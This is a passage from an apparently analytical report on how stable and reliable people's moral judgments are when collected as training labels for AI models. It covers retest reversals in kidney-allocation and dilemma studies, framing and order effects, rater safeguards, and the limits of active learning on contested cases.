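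One result in the kidney study seems to count against lasting disagreement between people. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. The researchers were surprised that the difference was so small.

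But this comparison understates how consistent people were. Each single-session model was trained on only about 60 answers, so two models of the same person could differ by chance. When the researchers simulated a participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the session models still made the same prediction for only 88.6% of pairs. The comparison between different people used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which would have made those models less noisy. Repeated answers to the same pair are better evidence of consistency because they can be compared directly, without fitting a model.

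A developer can run the test cheaply. If 100 raters judged an evenly split case twice and 80 gave the same verdict both times, the lasting share would be about 60%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The sessions need to be far enough apart that raters don't just remember their first answer, and the result would apply only to that interval. All three studies ended within about two weeks, and someone whose verdict holds for two weeks may still change their mind over a year.

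### Whether hard dilemmas are unusually unstable

Boerstler and colleagues report how often people departed from their dominant answer on the kidney pairs, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report how often two verdicts on a dilemma differed. The matching rates allow a comparison by the second measure, on which the contested kidney pairs had reversal rates of 18% to 21%, close to the 20% for the gas dilemma. People rating the dilemmas could also choose "neither", and about another 11% of ratings switched to or from that option.

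*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis that used data from the same project, found that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires on moral judgments in general. Correlations between rounds, changes in rating and reversals were all similar. Rehren had expected the dilemmas to be less stable because they set one obligation against another. The questionnaire data came from other studies with different participants, so the comparison could have missed small differences. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that people's moral judgments are unstable only in unusual dilemmas about trolleys and poisonous gas. Non-moral judgments can be unstable too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert who labelled the same Sumerian myths months apart changed many of the labels.

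Rehren's result need not conflict with the large gap between settled and contested kidney pairs. Rehren compared two kinds of question, questionnaire statements and dilemmas, and either kind can include both easy and contested cases. The kidney studies are better evidence about how contestedness affects reversals, because the same people judged settled and contested cases of a single kind.

Correlations can also hide the gap. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, write the reliability of a repeated measurement as

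reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

The correlation depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how much each person's answers change. If nearly everyone gives the same verdict, a few changed answers are enough to make the correlation low.

For a question with two answers, A and B, the correlation between rounds is 1 − *d*/(2*q*(1 − *q*)), where *d* is the share of people who reverse and *q* is the share who choose A in each round. A reversal rate of 16% on a case split 50–50 gives a correlation of 0.68, and so does a reversal rate of 3% on a case split 95–5. Judged by correlation alone, the two cases would seem equally stable, although people reversed themselves about five times as often on the first.

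Something similar probably happened with two dilemmas. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. In the other, someone could make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found almost the same correlation for both, 0.61 and 0.62, but 8% of ratings reversed on the surgeon and 16% on the shark. Most people probably reject killing the patient firmly, so their ratings would be close together and a few large reversals would pull the correlation down.

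The problem is most extreme for the settled kidney pairs. For two-way choices, the lasting share equals this correlation, and on those pairs it is about zero. Fewer than 1% of answers favoured the less popular patient. If even one of the 52 people had consistently chosen that patient, the figure would have been nearly 2%, so those rare answers must have been one-off departures. A correlation would therefore rank the most stable pairs in the study as the least reliable. The reversal rate is a better measure for a developer who wants to know whether a rater will give the same verdict again.

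### Close calls, slips and haste

The best-supported cause of instability is that the case is a close call for the person judging it. On the contested pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a participant's stability and the gap between the two patients' scores under that participant's own weights. That correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation in stability.

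Part of the correlation could be circular, because Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including the answers whose stability they wanted to explain. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from the other pairs, and still found that closer calls were less stable. But under their method, someone who answers erratically will appear to give little weight to anything, which makes every pair look like a close call. Boerstler and colleagues prevented this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since each study avoids the other's main weakness, the link between close calls and instability is probably real.

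Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, because it depends on how difficult a pair is for the participant. But this pattern doesn't settle what happens in people's minds, because the measurement view and the view that people construct their judgments both predict it.

Simple slips explain few of the reversals. After each choice, Boerstler and colleagues showed a message stating which patient was about to receive the kidney, and the participant could go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated pairs, but they departed from their usual answer in 12% to 14% of trials on contested pairs. Someone who had clicked on the wrong patient would probably have noticed the mistake from this message, though someone who had misread a patient's details might not have.

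The number of features to compare doesn't seem to matter much either. One settled pair differed in all five features, as many as any contested pair, and its average stability was 99.0%.

Haste does not appear to explain the reversals, so a developer probably couldn't prevent them by making raters slow down. On the evenly split pair, people took an average of 9.1 seconds (median 6) when they gave their most frequent answer and 13.7 seconds (median 8) when they departed from it. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that had taken at least nine seconds, average stability across the six repeated pairs was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly lower stability among people who took longer.

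Difficulty, rather than slowness itself, probably explains why slower answers are less stable, since people take longer over hard choices and waver more on them. Still, these results make it unlikely that a minimum response time would help much. They also fit better with the idea that people were weighing reasons when they departed from their usual answer than with the idea that they misreported a settled opinion through inattention.

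The size of the changes in the dilemma study gives this idea some further support. The average reversal between the first two rounds was 3.56 points on a scale that spans six, while someone who was almost undecided and wavered slightly might move only two points, from 3 to 5. Many people therefore switched from one fairly clear verdict to the opposite one, as Zaller and Feldman's teacher did over government spending. But some people may choose a number near one end of the scale whichever way they lean, so the size of a change is only weak evidence of how strongly they felt.

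### Changes of mind for a reason

A reversal isn't a sign of unreliability if the person has found a better argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for such reversals in three ways.

Almost half of the participants in the final round said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. But only 16.2% of participants said that this had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for 18.8% of the reversals between the first and second rounds and 19.0% of those between the second and third. People who reported changing their minds therefore reversed themselves hardly more often than everyone else.

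Self-reports can miss real reasons because people have limited insight into how they reach a verdict. They can also overcount reasoned reversals, since a person who changed their mind about one dilemma for a reason may have reversed another without one. The figure of a fifth is therefore imprecise, though neither problem is likely to be large enough to raise it to a majority.

The researchers also tested whether open-minded and reflective people reversed themselves more often, as they should if people were changing their minds for good reasons. Open-mindedness did not predict reversals. People who enjoyed thinking hard reversed slightly more often, while people who did better on puzzles that reward reflection reversed slightly less often. These weak, opposing effects don't support the idea that reflection explains the reversals, though the questionnaire about enjoying thought was unreliable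 in this sample.

Finally, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked whether people kept their new verdicts, as someone who had found a good argument should. The odds of reversing a verdict between the second and third rounds were 4.94 times as high if the person had already reversed it between the first and second. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

The odds ratio is less decisive than it looks. Combined with overall reversal rates of 14% and 12%, it implies that roughly a third of reversed verdicts changed back a week later, while about 9% of steady verdicts changed. This estimate is approximate because the statistical model also adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas. If it is about right, most reversals lasted at least another week. That does not show they were reasoned, since half the reversals of someone answering at random would also last. But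 they could include a minority of lasting changes that the participants did not report.

The pattern also can't show whether some people persistently waver on particular dilemmas, because one careless answer in the second round produces two reversals, one when the person departs from their usual verdict and another when they return to it.

The correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.74, perhaps because people were settling into a view, because they had begun to remember their earlier ratings, or because less careful participants had dropped out.

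Learning what other people think may also influence whether people reverse themselves. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 people everyday dilemmas from an online forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Each participant judged two dilemmas, then judged both again in the same session. In the control group, which picked topics for each dilemma between judgments and saw nothing about other people's views, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning the person changed their verdict or became less confident. When participants instead saw how forum users had divided on the case, but no arguments, 15.9% weakened.

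The control figure is low partly because people can remember what they answered a few minutes earlier, so it is a poor guide to reversals over a week. But the experiment shows that seeing a vote count alone can lead people to reverse a judgment. If raters learn how others voted between two sessions, some of their reversals will reflect that information. A developer who wants independent fresh judgments should not show raters the counts.

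### Four patterns of change

Keswani and colleagues tried to find out whether people were changing how they decided or applying the same standards inconsistently. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session. They then ran each participant's models on 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how much more often the models from different sessions agreed than they would by chance.

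Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions increased, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Random error around a fixed opinion would produce as much disagreement between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart, so the decline suggests some people's standards changed. Because the effect is small, most of the differences between sessions must have other causes.

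The researchers then split participants at the median on how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and on how similar their models stayed from session to session, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More similar | 147 | Came to rely on fewer features |
| More stable | Less similar | 49 | Came to rely on fewer features, after starting with more |
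| Less stable | More similar | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Less stable | Less similar | 153 | Kept using many features and changed their weights the most |

The table splits participants at the medians, so about half count as "less stable" however stable the whole group was. The table compares participants with one another, so it doesn't show that half of them were unreliable.

People who used more features were less stable. The researchers estimated that someone who relied equally on four features would be about 8 percentage points less stable than someone who relied equally on two. This may be because each extra feature is another thing a person can weigh differently on another day. Someone who always chooses the patient with more dependents will rarely hesitate unless both patients have the same number.

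The link could also run in the other direction, and inconsistent answers may only make a person's standard look complex. A model fitted to 60 erratic answers will pick up weak, accidental connections with many features. The same problem affects the largest group, whose answers and models both varied. Their feature weights seemed to change a great deal between sessions, but random answers would also produce such changes. The researchers acknowledge that this group may have answered more randomly than the others. Its members answered faster than the 55 people with unstable answers and steadier models, so haste may matter for some participants even though it doesn't explain instability on average. Models trained on this group's choices also predicted its members' other choices less accurately.

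The two more stable groups came to rely on fewer features as the study went on, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have become tired and looked only at what mattered most to them. Or they may have worked out their view through practice and found that some features didn't matter, much as Hoeffler and Ariely's students seemed to settle their preferences among unpleasant noises. Which explanation is right affects whether a model should follow the earlier or later answers.

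Each session took about 22 minutes and sessions were 45 hours apart on average, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off between sessions, though boredom with the task might not have. At the end of the study, the participants who had completed all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. Those in the more stable groups tended to credit more features than their choices reflected. If they had deliberately settled on a simpler standard, we might expect them to have reported it. But the mismatch was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

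Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot reveal why an individual changed and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too. The experiments on choice blindness are grounds for caution about trusting those reasons. The timing of the changes could also help explain them. If participants simplify because they are tired, they should use fewer features by the end of each session and more again at the start of the next, whereas a view they have worked out should carry over from one session to the next. About twenty answers from each part of a session would be too few to show this for one person, but a researcher could look for the pattern across several hundred people.

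## Whether framing, order and fatigue shift the answers of a whole group

When people reverse their verdicts at random, the reversals can cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour patient A over patient B. A week later, nine of them switch to B and nine of the other 40 switch to A, so 18 people have changed their verdicts but A still has 60 supporters. Now suppose the second survey describes the case in a way that makes B look better, and 15 people switch to B while only three switch to A. Again 18 people have changed their verdicts, but A's support has fallen to 48 and B now has the majority.

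Asking more people reduces random error, but not an error they all share. Suppose 53% of people would choose A if nothing pushed them either way, and the wording of the question raises this to 60%. With 100 raters, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70% and still includes 53%. With 1,000 raters, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the interval runs from 57% to 63% and wrongly excludes 53%.

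A framing effect is a change in verdicts caused by the wording of a case, and an order effect is a change caused by the case's place in a sequence. If these effects are large on contested cases, a developer could pay for thousands of fresh judgments and get an anchor that mostly reflects how the survey was set up.

### Shifts from layout and wording

In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, people labelled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports this result alongside a larger experiment of its own, with 917 annotators and 3,000 tweets. In that experiment, question order made much less difference, with 29.6% of tweets labelled as hate speech under one order and 28.2% under the other.

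Other changes to the layout mattered more. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen labelled 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech. Those who went through all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language labelled 33.5%. Both groups saw the same tweets and annotators were randomly assigned to a layout, so the layout probably accounts for most of the gap.

Moral judgments also shift with wording. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on the effect of positive or negative wording. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If people's leanings on a case follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations would move an even split to about 59–41.

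Some wordings shift answers far more than the average. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other is a gamble, with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saving no one. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

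Some participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because people who had already answered a question with the opposite wording were less affected by the wording of the second question. Demaree-Cotton leaves such experiments out of her review because participants decide what to do, not whether an act is right, and because the effects tend to be larger. But participants in the kidney studies also decide what to do, so a developer who uses similar questions can't ignore these results.

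Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the wording and order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were no less affected.

### Shifts from the order of cases

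The same participants judged two cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, someone flips a switch to divert it towards a single person. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into its path or by dropping a person through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when people judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it second, a shift from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. The average score for pushing the hiker changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

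The order of the cases affected judgments about principles less. About 60% of the philosophers agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, whichever case they had seen first. This gives followers of Rawls some reason to rely on people's principles where their verdicts on cases are unsteady. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study had found a 16-point gap on the same principle.

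*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) tested pairs of life-or-death legal cases on members of the public. In the first pair, a patient wants to end his life in the hospital so that his organs can save two others. He has multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. In the second pair, starving sailors in a lifeboat kill and eat a crew member. In one version they attack the apprentice while he sleeps, and in the other they draw lots and kill the captain with his consent.

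| Case | Verdict | When judged first | When judged second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with multiple sclerosis | Request granted | 62% | 39% |
| Patient with depression | Request granted | 21% | 9% |
| Apprentice killed in his sleep | Guilty | 71% | 82% |
| Captain killed after drawing lots | Guilty | 37% | 48% |

The order of the cases reversed the majority on the patient with multiple sclerosis. The changes in the two lifeboat verdicts could be due to chance. Participants also rated how reasonable the sailors' defence was, however, and for the killing of the apprentice that rating fell from 51.5 to 36.2 out of 100 when the case came second, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

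A developer can't correct for order by assuming that each verdict moves towards the one before it. Verdicts on the patient with multiple sclerosis did move towards the earlier, stricter verdict on depression, but judgments of the apprentice's killers moved away from the earlier, more lenient verdict on the captain's killers. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* suggests instead that earlier cases can make later judgments stricter but not more lenient. All four rows of the table fit this rule, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results don't, because their participants were slightly more lenient about pushing the hiker when they had judged the switch first.

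### Net shifts and individual changes

Demaree-Cotton's estimate that framing changes about 20% of judgments is an average of 30 effects, which range from 4 to 40 percentage points. It includes only statistically significant effects, so the average over all the comparisons in her table would be lower. Three of the four effects above 30 points come from one study with 25 people in each group.

Most of these experiments gave each version of a case to a different group of people, so the difference between the groups is only the smallest share of people whose verdict the wording could have changed. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other approve of an act, the wording might change the verdicts of 20 people in every 100, all in the same direction, or of 50 in every 100, with 35 changing in one direction and 15 in the other.

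Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups can't by themselves show how much framing affects people. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Such a test needs a comparison group that sees the same version twice. Otherwise, reversals that would have happened anyway will be counted as framing effects.

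Someone estimating the share of a population that favours A needs only the difference between the groups, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, but they may not cancel in the next panel. In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table, participants judged whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one person to save several others. When the text called the shooter "you", 19% of non-philosophers and 36% of philosophers said yes. When it called the shooter "Jim", the figures were 53% and 9%. A panel with equal numbers of each group would have moved only from 27.5% to 31%, and the wording would have seemed to have almost no effect.

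### Whether contested cases are more exposed

Framing and order, like random noise, should affect answers most on contested cases, where more people are close to switching. If people's leanings follow a bell curve, a push that turns an even split into 59–41 would lower a 99% share only to about 98%.

Direct evidence is harder to find. *On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) reports two studies in which people's intuitions about particular cases were often stable and people had some awareness of which ones were. This fits the finding that confident judgments were less vulnerable to order effects, but the second study compared only about 30 people in each order. It also concerns how sure people were, not how divided they were as a group, and a case can split a population evenly even when everyone is certain.

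Koriat (2013) offers indirect support. When people made the same choices five times, those who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to repeat it. But the choices were personal preferences, and Koriat studied how each person's choices varied, not whether an outside influence shifted everyone's choices in the same direction.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the idea in a different way and found no support for it. They asked philosophers whether they had held a stable opinion on the issues before the experiment, and 40% said they had one on the boxcar problems. Order affected these philosophers at least as much as the others. The two results may be compatible, because confidence in a particular judgment could predict its stability better than a general claim to have a stable opinion. A developer who wants to screen judgments should ask about confidence case by case and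 check whether the confident answers move less.

In most comparisons between cases, judgments moved more on the more contested case. Ratings of flipping the switch, which were near the middle of the scale, moved more than ratings of pushing the hiker, which were clearly negative. The verdict on multiple sclerosis moved twice as far as the verdict on depression. In the lifeboat pair, however, ratings moved more for the apprentice's case, even though the captain's had divided people slightly more evenly. These are only a few cases, and researchers chose them because they expected order effects.

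Demaree-Cotton also suspects that dilemmas are unusually susceptible to framing, because framing effects outside ethics are weaker where people hold strong attitudes, but says this needs research. A direct test would apply the same change of wording to many cases, from settled to evenly split, and compare the shifts. Until someone runs that test, the claim that contested cases are more susceptible is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

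### How selection changes what raters see

Active selection also changes the sequence of cases raters see. In the example with 1,000 cases and one rater, it raised the contested share from 10% to 61%. Someone judging the selected cases sees far fewer clear ones than the rater saw when giving the original labels. The mix can change again in the next round because the model has changed.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues studied what happens when clear cases become rare. They had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

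For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, that share fell in steps to about 4%. By the end, the second group was rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than it had at the start, while the first group was rejecting about as many as before. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the second group had begun to count milder ones as unethical.

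Warnings may not prevent this. In a simpler version, people judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue, and began to call purple dots blue once blue ones became rare. They did so even when Levari and colleagues warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. The researchers did not try warnings or payment with the ethical proposals.

A similar change could affect fresh judgments. If a model already handles clear wrongs correctly, active selection will leave most of them out, and raters may become stricter about the remaining cases. But active selection also leaves out clearly acceptable cases, which should make raters more lenient. The net effect probably depends on which kind of clear case disappears faster. Choices between two kidney patients may be less affected, because raters compare the patients directly and don't have to decide what counts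 as "unethical".

### When a larger panel does worse

When a shared influence makes most raters wrong, adding raters increases the error. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* when they reanalysed a laboratory study in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, and specialists supplied the correct answers. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. The miss rate rose further as the researchers combined three, five and then seven judgments by majority vote.

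Adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each rater tends to give, even when that answer is wrong. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three raters, 71% with seven and about 98% with 101.

Rarity had opposite effects in the two experiments. People overlooked rare cancer cells but found more ethical faults when serious ones were rare. The students who looked at cells knew the proportion of cancerous images in each block, which may have encouraged them to give the common answer when they were unsure. A developer can't predict from the mix of cases alone which way raters' answers will shift.

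Contested moral cases have no specialist's answer, so the majority can't be called wrong in the same sense. But a large panel can still make a majority look decisive when it depends on an accident such as the order of the cases. If 1,001 people judged the patient with multiple sclerosis first, another 1,001 judged him second, and the shares stayed at 62% and 39%, the two panels would almost certainly reach opposite verdicts.

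Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Raters got feedback on a separate set of images, and their misses and false alarms were more evenly balanced when half of those images were cancerous than when 20% were. Another remedy was to ask raters for probabilities and use the images with known answers to correct their tendency to guess too low. With the 20% feedback set, panels of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells after this correction, compared with 28% for panels that gave yes-or-no answers.

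Both remedies depend on known answers. For moral judgments, a developer could use settled cases instead, but a correction that works on those may not work on contested cases, where different factors may skew people's answers.

### What fatigue could do

Tired raters might answer at random or default to the same answer. If 10% of answers became coin tosses, a 60% share for answer A would fall only to 59%, while a 99% share would fall to about 94%. Random answers would therefore mainly affect settled cases. A shared default would shift contested cases more than random answers would. If 10% of answers went to A by default, the 60% share would rise to 64%.

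Levari and colleagues' results suggest that a long session doesn't necessarily shift a group's answers. Students who saw a steady mix of proposals were as likely to reject ambiguous ones at the end as at the beginning. But they could take a break after every 24 proposals, and if fatigue had led them to answer ambiguous proposals at random, the share they rejected might barely have changed.

In the tweet experiment, some annotators judged up to 50 tweets for one label and then judged the same tweets for the other. They labelled 59.0% as offensive when that task came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Fatigue would produce these drops if tired annotators defaulted to "no", but having already judged the same tweets by another standard might also produce them. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue only as a possible explanation for a related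 result. Models matched the offensive-language labels less well when those labels came from the second batch, but this did not happen with the hate speech labels.

Neither experiment assigned some people to long sessions and others to short ones, so neither can separate fatigue from practice, boredom and the influence of earlier cases. Keswani and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining why their participants came to rely on fewer features of the kidney patients. The evidence for fatigue here is much weaker than the evidence for framing and order effects.

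### Safeguards and their limits

Showing each rater the cases in a different random order prevents one accidental sequence from shifting everyone's answers, but the average over many sequences is not a neutral verdict. Neither of the legal researchers' two orders produced an even split on the request of the patient with multiple sclerosis, yet combining them makes the public look evenly divided, with 100 of 199 people granting it. A developer should therefore record the order and compare answers by position.

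Asking each person about only one case would eliminate order effects, but it would require recruiting a new person for every judgment. It would also prevent people from comparing cases, and Landy and colleagues found that comparing cases can reverse how people rank them.

A developer can give different wordings to different raters and trust a verdict more if it stays the same. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) used this kind of design, asking about 15 cases with one of four words: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference between two wordings when about 60% of raters give a particular answer, a developer would need roughly 770 raters for each wording. With 300 judgments on one case, split evenly between the two wordings, the difference would have to be about 16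 points.

If the verdict does change with the wording, averaging won't settle it, because the average depends on the mix of wordings. Philosophers chose the gamble 79% of the time when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when they were described as lives saved. Using equal numbers of each wording would give an average of about 56%. Using two wordings about deaths and one about lives saved would give 63%, if both wordings about deaths had the same effect. Giving both the deaths and the lives saved for each outcome may work better. The review of unreliable moral judgments cites work outside ethics in which fuller descriptions made framing effects disappear.

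Someone also has to decide which changes of wording are irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts that replacing "Jim" with "you" is one of them, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. If people answer the two versions differently, they could have a good moral reason, and averaging their answers would hide the difference.

Mixing a constant proportion of settled cases in with the contested ones should prevent the shift that Levari and colleagues found, since the students who saw a steady mix did not change. Placing settled cases early and late in a session would also help to reveal random answers from tired raters. But to restore the original mix of one contested case in ten, the developer would have to add nine settled cases for every contested one. A half-and-half mix would require fewer settled cases and keep conditions the same across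 future rounds, but it would not match the conditions under which people gave the stored labels. A steady mix also holds raters to one standard without showing that the standard is right.

Short sessions limit fatigue, if there is any, and reduce the number of earlier cases that can influence a judgment. They can't remove order effects, which appeared in experiments with only two cases, and they don't reduce the effects of wording.

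Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) describes two that other researchers have proposed for controversial topics: reminding raters that their opinions may bias them, and asking them to label as they think most people would. The second made labels more consistent, but it asks raters to predict other people's answers. A rater who thinks patient A should get the kidney but expects most people to choose patient B would answer "B", so the developer would collect a forecast of public opinion instead of the rater's moral judgment.

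## Whether labels on contested cases help a model learn

Careful wording and a varied order can make a group's answers more trustworthy, but a developer who trains on those answers also needs the model to learn something from each one. Active selection is meant to ensure this by choosing the cases where a label would be most informative, but it relies on assumptions that tend not to hold for contested cases.

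### The assumptions of active learning

The standard loop, as Gruber and colleagues describe it, assumes one true label per case, but people split 53–47 on the kidney pair, so it has no widely shared verdict. If the developer wants the model to learn that split, one person's answer gives very little information about it. The assumption can still hold if the developer models each person separately.

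Even then, participants sometimes depart from their usual answers, so the loop's assumption of error-free labels is wrong. A contested case also needs several answers to match the reliability of one answer on a settled case, so the assumption that all labels cost the same is wrong too.

Gruber and colleagues conclude that the usual selection rules are unsuitable where people plausibly disagree, partly because those rules leave out the option of labelling a case more than once. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave most of the testing to others. How much the rules' broken assumptions matter in practice depends on how noisy the labels are and which cases the noise affects.

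### Noise near the decision boundary

Suppose patient A has one more dependent than patient B, but B would gain *x* more years of life. A participant who thinks a dependent is worth 12 years will choose A when *x* is below 12 and B when it is above. The developer knows only that this threshold is between 0 and 20 years.

If the participant never makes a mistake, the developer can ask about *x* = 10 and then halve the remaining range with each question. After ten questions, the range is about a week wide. Ten values of *x* chosen at random would leave a range of about 3.6 years on average.

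Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, worked out how much of this advantage remains when some answers are wrong. If the participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time, no matter how close the case was, the error in the estimate would still shrink exponentially, though more slowly. Each answer would make half the range less likely instead of ruling it out, and the developer could use that to choose the next question.

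Real participants choose less consistently as a case gets closer to the threshold *θ* for choosing A. Castro and Nowak describe this with a number *κ*. Near the threshold, the gap between 50% and the chance of choosing A is proportional to |*x* − *θ*| raised to the power *κ* − 1, where *x* is the case's position on the same scale as *θ*. With *κ* = 1, the chance jumps from one side of 50% to the other. With *κ* = 2, it crosses 50% in a straight line, and with larger values it flattens out around 50%.

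They then calculate how fast the excess error can fall as the number of labels *n* grows. Excess error is the error beyond that of a model that knows the threshold exactly. For *κ* above 1, the best possible rates, ignoring logarithmic factors, are

active selection: *n* to the power −*κ*/(2*κ* − 2)

random selection: *n* to the power −*κ*/(2*κ* − 1)

The table converts these rates into the number of labels needed to cut the excess error to a tenth.

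| Answers near the threshold | Active selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Jump across 50% (*κ* = 1) | A fixed number of extra labels | 10 times as many labels |
| Cross 50% in a straight line (*κ* = 2) | 10 times | 32 times |
| Flatter (*κ* = 3) | 22 times | 46 times |
| Much flatter (*κ* = 10) | 63 times | 79 times |
| Limit of coin tosses | 100 times | 100 times |

Castro and Nowak think the straight-line case is the most likely in practice, and active selection still saves many labels in that case. Its advantage disappears as answers near the threshold approach an even split. These results are rates for large numbers of labels and leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to predict what would happen with 300 labels.

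Disagreement also flattens the curve. If each question goes to a different person, and people value a dependent at anything from 0 to 20 years, the share choosing A will fall gradually as *x* rises, even if every person is perfectly firm. A model of the group can then predict answers to questions near the middle little better than chance. Modelling people separately should show a sharper threshold for those with firm views.

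The problem is harder when a whole range of cases is evenly split. Either verdict on these cases is as good as the other, so the developer should stop asking about them. But distinguishing a 53–47 split from an exact tie would take roughly 3,000 answers, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2021), in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, prove that if such ranges may exist and the cases are spread fairly evenly, no active method can improve on the worst-case rate of random selection, though one may still save a constant share of the labels. Because a selection rule can't reliably detect a tie, a developer has reason to cap the number of answers collected on any one case.

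Excess error also gives contested cases little weight. A model that picks the less popular patient in a 53–47 pair will mispredict 53% of answers instead of 47%, while the same mistake on the most settled kidney pair would raise the error from 0.3% to 99.7%. Mistakes on near-ties are therefore tolerable if the only goal is to predict answers, but not if the goal is to reach the right verdict on those cases.

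### Simulated participants who waver or change their minds

In a 2024 paper, Keswani and colleagues tested active learning on simulated participants. Each participant gave every feature of a patient a weight between −1 and 1, added up the weighted features and chose the patient with the higher total. A program asked 5 to 50 questions and then predicted the participant's choices on 1,000 new pairs of patients. The researchers compared random questions with two rules for choosing questions, using 50 participants in each setting. One rule chose the pair closest to the model's decision boundary, and the other, a Bayesian rule, used mutual information. Both rules beat random questions when participants were perfectly consistent.

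The researchers then added noise in two ways. In the first, the participant weighed the patients correctly, and a random amount then shifted the comparison. This resembles the measurement view. The Bayesian rule still beat random questions when noise was high, and at one noise level it did better after as few as 20 questions. The boundary rule lost its advantage as the noise grew.

In the second, the participant's weights varied from question to question, as they might for someone who thinks of different considerations each time. Both rules then did about as well as choosing questions at random at almost every level of noise.

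However, the second test was noisier than the first. At the same noise setting, varying the weights shifts the comparison between patients about four times as much, because the error in each weight is multiplied by the difference between the patients. With five features, a noise setting of 2 would reverse about 12% of answers to random pairs in the first test and about 32% in the second. The difference between the tests' results may therefore come partly from the amount of noise.

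The kind of noise probably matters too. The Bayesian rule tends to select pairs in which the patients differ greatly, because the answers to those pairs depend strongly on the weights. Large differences make noise of a fixed size matter less, but if the weights themselves vary, the noise grows with the differences and choosing such pairs helps much less.

Active selection could work well on moral cases if people's instability is mostly of the first kind, but the results of the kidney studies fit either kind.

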